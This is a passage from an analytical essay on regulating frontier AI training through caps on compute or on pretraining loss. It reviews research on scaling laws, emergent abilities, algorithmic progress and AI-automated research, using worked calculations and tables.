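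Later work gives mixed support for fixed thresholds. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models of different sizes on an artificial recall task and found that all but the very smallest acquired the same ability at nearly the same loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities as appearing abruptly and at random while loss falls smoothly. It cites a theory that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and that these small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth curve. If chance affects when a model learns each skill, its loss indicates roughly how much it has learned but not exactly which skills it has.

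The order in which abilities appear may still be predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of simple tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81, and models usually learned combined tasks after their components. The researchers could also use the models' internal representations to predict progress on simple combined tasks they had not yet tested. Nobody has shown that this works for an ability like finding flaws in software, and Pachocki accepts that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values of loss.

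### How a limit on loss differs from one on compute

A limit on physical compute lets a developer use a more efficient pretraining method to reach a lower loss with the permitted operations. A limit on loss prevents this, because a better method would only reduce the compute needed to reach the limit.

A loss limit also avoids the main difficulty of capping effective compute, which is estimating algorithmic efficiency. Developers can measure loss throughout a run and stop before it falls below the limit. They can sometimes also predict the final loss when the run begins, as with GPT-4.

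The disadvantage is that more developers can reach a fixed limit each year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years. A regulator that began by watching a handful of companies would eventually have to watch many more.

### A worked example of the unknown floor

To estimate how long a compute cap would delay reaching the 0.68 to 0.70 window, we need to know how much of the current loss is reducible. Pachocki says the floor, the part that can't be reduced, is unknown for OpenAI's data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the form of its fit, including a floor, but not the constants.

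The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It borrows the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, which comes from general text rather than OpenAI's code. To go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the window, effective compute must grow by a factor of

((0.76 − floor) ÷ (0.69 − floor))^(1/0.154)

With a floor of 0.3, for example, the reducible loss must fall from 0.46 to 0.39. The ratio of the two is 1.18, and 1.18 to the power 6.5 is 2.9.

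| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed | Time under the example cap, methods fixed | Time without the cap, methods fixed | Time under the cap, methods improving 3 times a year | Time without the cap, methods improving 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 1.4 years | 5 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.3 | 2.9 times | 2.3 years | 8 months | 8 months | 5 months |
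| 0.5 | 7.7 times | 4.4 years | 15 months | 16 months | 9 months |

The floor changes the length of the delay but not the relative pace. With methods improving threefold, the cap postpones a loss of 0.69 by about two months if the floor is zero and by about seven months if it is 0.5.

The floor also determines how much compute equal steps in loss take. If the floor is zero, lowering loss from 0.83 to 0.76, then to 0.69 and then to 0.62 multiplies the compute needed by 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. If it is 0.5, the same steps multiply it by 4.7, 7.7 and 20. With a floor of 0.5, a series of limits at equal intervals of loss would therefore become much stricter as it went on. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so the later intervals might need to be narrower to catch the same change in ability.

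Different assumptions change the answers considerably. With a floor of 0.5, using the exponent of 0.185 from *Scaling Laws for Code* reduces the required growth from 7.7 to 5.4 times. OpenAI's published losses also fit poorly with the growth rate assumed elsewhere. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a loss of 0.91, and OpenAI had reached 0.76 by 2026. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year for three of those years, an exponent of 0.154 would imply that reducible loss fell by a factor of 3.5. The floor would then have to be about 0.70, which would make most of Pachocki's window unreachable. More probably, the effective compute of OpenAI's base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further) grew more slowly, or the exponent is smaller for this data.

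### Reasoning and the flat part of the curve

A limit on loss misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that reasoning before answering raises capability greatly without lowering a model's log-perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but its successors did not immediately build on it. Yet growth in the ECI sped up during those years, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

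Pachocki replies that later training depends on what pretraining has made possible. GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives his view some support. It describes models trained on human chess games and then improved with reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and with more pretraining data, each increase in reinforcement-learning compute improved results more. A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern when pretrained on mathematical text.

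Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that a loss limit would restrain capability less than its supporters hope. Holding pretraining loss at 0.70 might reduce what developers gain from a given amount of reinforcement learning, but they could still use more of it. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose as total compute grew. The long gap between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models shows that an ability can remain largely unused well after a model reaches the relevant loss, so tests run when the model first reaches that loss might miss it.

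The curve became steep again in 2026. thezvi sees a large fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and another from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to automation. The acceleration coincided with the advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, which is consistent with his account. But as thezvi notes, loss and mathematical ability could improve together without one causing the other, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

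Toby Ord, who also questioned the returns to compute, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict and later models would look worse than they were, so some of the flat stretch could be unmeasured progress.

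### When lower loss does not mean better answers

Ten months before Pachocki's post, researchers at Google DeepMind had shown that loss can favour the less accurate of two models. As Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, explain, the measure combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. For a model that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence q in its choice,

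loss = −a × ln q − (1 − a) × ln(1 − q)

where a is its accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident has a loss of 0.47. One that is right only 85 per cent of the time, with 85 per cent confidence, has a loss of 0.42. The second has the better score because its confidence matches its accuracy.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a mistake in a long text can have little effect on the average loss. In their example, a model must copy a string of ones and zeros. If it copies a very long string of zeros with near certainty, changing the last zero to a one hardly affects its predictions, so it wrongly ends the copy with a zero. If the model gave the correct last digit a probability of 0.1 per cent, the mistake would add only 0.007 to the average loss over a thousand digits. The researchers saw the predicted pattern in a small model of their own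 and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. One wrong token can break a computer program, so the same problem could affect loss measured on code.

Pachocki's claim about large improvements on a fixed dataset concerns a trend across generations of models, so these results do not refute it. They are a bigger problem for a legal limit on loss, because small differences in loss would decide what a developer may train. In one comparison in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with a pretraining loss of 2.71 did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than a version with a loss of 2.61. The better model differed only in its stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training. A developer could use such methods to stay above a loss limit while producing a more capable final model.

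*The Coverage Principle* (2025) found cases in which models with lower loss did worse when they made many attempts and the best was kept. It proposes measuring coverage instead, which did track the results in these cases. Because success over many attempts is a good indicator of what reinforcement learning can achieve, coverage might be a better basis for a limit than loss, though it would still not account for the later training itself.

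### Comparing one developer with another

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer.

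Other developers divide text differently, and the effect can be large. If one company's tokens are 10 per cent longer than another's, an equally good model has a loss per token about 10 per cent higher, or 0.84 instead of 0.76. That difference is larger than the one between 0.76 and Pachocki's next window. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the effect of token length:

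bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

This does not remove the effect of training data. A company whose models learn from a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's test than one whose models are trained mostly on other material, even if the models are equally capable overall. Du and colleagues faced the same problem and suggested a public test set, with scores adjusted for vocabulary size. But developers could train on a public set, deliberately or by accident, and lower their loss without improving their models. Under a limit, they might instead leave out data resembling the test to keep their loss high. An outside body could make both harder by holding a secret and varied test set, but it would need access to each company's base models, which companies do not normally release.

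## Whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute

The first two views differ most over a cap that covers experiments as well as training runs, because only under the first would such a cap slow the search for better methods. Algorithmic progress could depend on compute both because researchers need it to find better methods and because developers may need large training runs to benefit fully from them.

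### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they built on. He chose methods that developers had adopted over those that researchers cited most. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware used.

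Many of the innovations took little compute. The Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

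Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

He thinks the estimate overstates a cap's effect in one respect. Researchers at leading companies had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. Under a cap they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, use the same chips for longer, or look for methods that are cheaper to test.

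The estimate understates the effect in other respects. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and confirming that a method still works in a large model can take far more compute than discovering it. The catalogue also omits the earlier research behind each method and the secret methods of closed companies, which often work at the largest scales.

Among new methods that needed significant compute to develop, the amount used is rising by about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. The example cap is much looser. If it started at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, it would permit single training runs of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, which is 25 times the median for all of a paper's experiments combined. If both trends continued, the median would not reach the cap until about 2035. A cap on the size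 of training runs would therefore hardly restrict this kind of research, though a cap on total research compute might.

### Gains that grow with scale

A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a large training run to show its full value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, looked for the innovations responsible for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

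The group first trained small Transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements the group did not test, such as better data, the total came to less than 100-fold.

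The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that loss fell faster with compute for Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the group's figure for training budgets in 2023, gave Transformers a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data to Chinchilla's multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both grow with compute, make up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

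If the same share applied to future progress, a cap would slow algorithmic gains even if it left experiments alone. Suppose methods improve threefold a year without a cap, or 0.48 OOM. If 88 per cent of that slows in proportion to the growth of training runs and the rest continues as before,

algorithmic gain under the cap = 0.88 × 0.48 × (0.2 ÷ 0.7) + 0.12 × 0.48 ≈ 0.18 OOM a year

Methods would then improve only about 1.5-fold a year, and the relative pace would be (0.2 + 0.18) ÷ (0.7 + 0.48), or 0.32. This is close to the first view's result for a cap on all research compute, although here the cap covers only training runs.

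The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it attributes the whole advantage of Transformers to scale when even the smallest models showed some of it. The 88 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it depends on extrapolating from very small models and better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. Scale-dependent gains remained the majority when the gap between the two exponents was changed by a quarter in either direction. But Ho and colleagues, using their statistical model of past results, had estimated that the Transformer contributed only a sevenfold gain, or about a fifth of algorithmic progress, compared with 72 per cent in the MIT group's extrapolation.

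The MIT results also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows no progress beyond that initial doubling when compared with ordinary Transformers, but appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs keeps widening. Past rates measured against old methods may therefore overstate how fast developers will improve on the methods they use now.

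The group argues that limits on compute would also hinder discovery. An innovation whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make results worse, so researchers who can't do large training runs could overlook it. The Transformer is a mixed example. Barnett's catalogue shows that its inventors needed little compute, but most of its estimated advantage came later, in much larger models.

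Data may be easier to improve without large runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two changes in a small-scale experiment. One replaced GPT-2's training recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the other replaced a 2019 collection of web pages with a carefully filtered one from 2025. The better data accounted for most of the gain. Small models trained to predict which text will improve performance can do this kind of filtering. If data is also the main source of progress at the frontier, much of this work could continue under a cap on training runs. But the MIT group warns that results from small datasets may not carry over to the largest runs, which need so much text that developers may have to accept lower quality.

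### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

When experiments are scarce, researchers can choose them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far such work can replace compute. They combined research compute K and labour L in a standard economic formula:

research effort = [w × K^s + (1 − w) × L^s]^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

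Here w is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour increases tenfold. Research effort then rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but barely rises if σ is close to zero, because the fixed supply of compute limits it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor must be easy to substitute for each other. This version of the model gave a σ of 2.58.

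A second version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace experiments.

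The data are not enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments and other development work used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much.

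Even if the second version is right, it does not support the first view. The ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same whether both grow fivefold a year or a cap limits both to 1.58-fold growth. Researchers could still run as many near-frontier experiments under the cap, because the frontier models would be smaller too, and methods would improve as fast as without it. If only training runs were capped, the number of such experiments would rise about threefold a year. The first view depends on a further assumption, such as that researchers can recognise promising methods only at scales the cap rules out.

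### When AI does the research

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all the work of AI researchers, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress might then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if the growing research effort outweighed the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main obstacles they see are the limited number of experiments the chips can run and the months it takes to train each new model. They expect better methods to ease both by making experiments and training runs more efficient.

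Whether the first obstacle is decisive depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above one, automated researchers could in principle set off explosive growth with fixed compute. If σ is below one, such growth would require proportional improvements to become easier to find as methods advance, which they consider fairly implausible.

Some recent models of pacing use a simpler relationship between compute and research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that

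speed of progress = research productivity at the current capability × (research compute)^(1/2)

Because the speed grows with the square root of research compute, four times as much compute only doubles it. If research compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, the speed at a fixed level of capability doubles every year. If research compute grows 1.58-fold a year, that speed rises by 26 per cent a year.

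Productivity also rises as AI systems become better researchers. Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that productivity increases tenfold over that period. Without restrictions, the period lasts 18 months, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Progress speeds up so much that the second half of the capability scale takes only about three of the 18 months.

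In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan solves the equation for the date when the period ends. It ends once the square root of research compute, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. Applying the same solution to other limits gives these durations:

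| Research compute from the start of the period | Whole period | First half of the capability scale | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4 times a year | 18 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| Falls to a fifth, then grows 4 times a year | 28 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| Grows 1.58 times a year | 25 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| Does not grow | 32 months | 24 months | 8 months |

Under the 1.58-fold cap, progress is 16 times as fast by the end of the period, with growth in compute contributing a factof only 1.6 and rising productivity a factor of ten. The cap adds less than seven months, and even a complete freeze on research compute adds only 14 months.

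These figures assume that the cap covers all capability research and begins when AI first automates machine-learning engineering. An earlier cap could have a much larger effect. If it left the developer with a tenth as much research compute at the start of the period, the remaining progress would take 4.7 years under the cap. The result also depends on the exponent of one half, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. If the uncapped period still lasts 18 months, an exponent of one quarter gives 21 months under the cap, and an exponent of one gives 31 months.

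The AI Futures Project used its own, more detailed model to study limits on how companies divide their compute. Once AI had fully automated software engineering, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. The remaining 5 per cent could go to capability research. The modellers added another 5 per cent to this share because some safety research also improves capability.

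This total of 10 per cent is a fifth of the unrestricted share in Gan's model, as in the second row of the table. Gan's equation supports the AI Futures Project's criticism that fixed limits add most of their time early, since about nine of the ten added months fall in the first half. This criticism applies less to a growth cap. The cap adds less time overall, but it adds about two months to the second half instead of one because research compute keeps falling further behind its uncapped path.

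The AI Futures Project also modelled a rule under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Progress under this rule was faster than under the compute limits at low capability levels and slower at high ones. In terms of Gan's equation, the rule limits research productivity, which matters most late in the period.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Gan assumes a value for how much AI will raise research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this effect from existing data and concluded that the feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself.

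Their calculation covers one round of the cycle. In historical data, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 appears to add 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Efficiency and research effort have grown at roughly the same rate, about threefold a year, so the calculation assumes that multiplying effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. To sustain an acceleration, the extra 6.5 points must therefore raise research effort by at least another factor of 2.7, or about 15 per cent more effort for each ECI point.

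The best available estimate is that each ECI point raises research effort by about 9 per cent. It is based on reports from Anthropic's staff that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. At that rate, a gain of 6.5 points raises research effort only 1.75-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high, but they also expect each point to raise research effort by more as AI takes on more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

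Below the threshold, feedback amplifies the effect of growth in compute and staff but cannot replace that growth. If both grew at a third of their former rate, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow at a third of its former rate too, so the slowdown would still be proportional, as in the first view. Above the threshold, progress could accelerate under a cap, even with no growth in compute or staff.

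Such an acceleration might be short. If two necessary parts of training each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles, and further gains have to come from the other part. A similar limit applies to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many tasks that complement one another, so the tasks only people can do slow overall progress until AI can do them too. Its model leaves out experimental compute, which could be a further bottleneck.

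### How to measure the dependence on compute

AI companies could directly test how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

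Suppose a randomised trial gave one group of teams a quarter as much compute as another, with the same number of researchers. If the group with less compute made nearly as much progress, that would strongly support the second view. Half as much progress would match Gan's square root, and a quarter as much would mean that progress was proportional to experimental compute. The company would also need to test the new methods in training runs of several sizes, including some near the frontier. Otherwise, it could miss gains that appear only at large scale, which a cap on training runs would be most likely to delay.

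## Whether sudden jumps lie in the models or in the benchmarks

A growth cap lets training compute rise smoothly, but capability may not rise smoothly with it. If scores on some task stay near zero through several years of permitted growth and then leap, there will have been little warning under the cap. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether such leaps happen in the models or come from the way people score the models.

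### Abilities that appeared at scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper plots published scores against training compute. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

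One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, failed at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP but succeeded at 2.5 × 10²⁴. There was no PaLM model between those two, so the plot can't show whether the score climbed steadily or leapt at one point. Training compute takes about 16 months to grow that much without the example cap and 4.6 years with it, so a cap would leave time for more models in between.

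Wei and colleagues thought these compute levels could change. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not. The researchers suggested that better data and changes in architecture might explain the difference.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose loss falls smoothly as models grow, so that the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly. If an answer of n tokens counts only when all of them are right, the third view's formula for independent steps gives a score of pⁿ. The average number of wrong tokens is n × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. For an answer of 20 tokens, the two measures give very different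 pictures of the same progress:

| Chance that each token is right | Answers entirely right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Going from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors but barely changes the score. Small tests make early progress even harder to see. On a test of 100 such questions, a model at 70 per cent would score zero about 92 per cent of the time.

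Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than chance would explain.

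"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of these appeared under just two metrics: exact match with the target text, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

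### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. For example, the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found on exam questions remain under the Brier score. Jason Wei's reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to a BIG-Bench task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Loss on that task bends sharply at a certain scale, and scores that give partial credit rise at the same point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs.

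Chance may account for some of the rest. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell how much the result would vary if they trained it again. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. With only one run at each size, a sudden jump could appear simply because the run at one size mostly failed and the run at the next mostly succeeded.

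Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups of runs when they used a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring method did not create the groups. In their experiments, no run succeeded below a certain size. Above that minimum, some runs succeeded at sizes well below those where most did.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with two existing Qwen2.5 models. They replaced part of the top of each network with random values, then trained each model 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mix, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group never learned to answer in the required format and so scored near zero, while the other scored at least as well as random guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the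 format. Learning an answer format is a limited kind of ability, and nobody knows whether frontier training runs vary as much.

### Real tasks are often all-or-nothing

Even a jump that comes entirely from how a benchmark scores answers can matter in practice. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23, where an answer of 37 is no help to the user even if it would earn partial credit. The same is true of a program that must run or a cyberattack that must succeed. Under a cap, a model that gets 90 per cent of tokens right may look harmless on such a task, although it has already made most of the progress towards being useful.

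Smooth metrics are therefore valuable mainly as a warning, which requires choosing them in advance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, because researchers often find the smooth metric only after a jump in the one they care about. It adds that one of the best ways to discover new abilities is to release a model and see how people use it, and that discovering them this way depends on whether the model succeeds at people's tasks.

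### Predicting benchmark scores in two steps

A smooth metric would help a regulator most if it could predict a model's all-or-nothing score before the model is trained. When Wei replied to the critics, he had seen no substantial evidence that this was possible. Researchers have since tried it by predicting loss from compute and then converting loss into a score.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions instead of the loss on general text. For the first step they fitted a formula with the same form as the Chinchilla law. The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

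score = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

where b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the possible gain, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise and k is its steepness. A weak model has a high loss and scores at the level of chance. As loss falls through L₀ the score rises quickly, and then it flattens near the maximum.

They fitted both steps to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion. Training all the small models took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the two large ones. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores for both models. The average error over all eight was about four points. Predicting scores directly from model size and data, without the intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

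The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests, where it underestimated accuracy by about 17 per cent of its true value, so a regulator relying on it would have expected a weaker model. Predictions tended to be poor on benchmarks where a small model's results fluctuated a lot late in training, which gave some advance warning. The method's success also depended on the form of the questions. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the full text of each answer. If the model had been required to reply with a letter instead, the small models would have given no useful trend, because models can do this only once they have several billion parameters.

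Meta had used a similar method for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company fitted the S-curve to both small experimental models and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Including the Llama 2 models helps to locate the upper part of the curve, but no such older, larger models exist at the frontier.

### Where the predictions fail

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from compute partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. The figure fell to 40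 per cent when they compared that probability with those of the other options, and fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 3 per cent and the most likely wrong one 2 per cent, while a larger model gives the same two answers 6 and 8 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Using the Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options.

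Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. That share includes only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clean S-shaped rise would be excluded. This seems fair for forecasting, because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat lower part.

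Small changes in method also altered the trends. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean scaling law in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The second group offered fewer answer choices, and its experiments differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they think better measurement might overcome some of the problems.

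More flexible methods have since reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for S-curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated ARC-Challenge accuracy during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 13 points with an exponential curve based on loss, 7 with an S-curve and 2 with a proxy other than loss.

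A more basic limitation is that the relation between loss and score depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss tracks capability across architectures and tokenizers as long as the pretraining data are the same. Developers change their data with each generation, so a curve that converts loss into scores for this year's models may be wrong for next year's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training shifts scores as well.

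### Two steep rises in 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, and the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* gave 0.5 per cent as the best score of any frontier model at the test's release in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name on 24 July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's model on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

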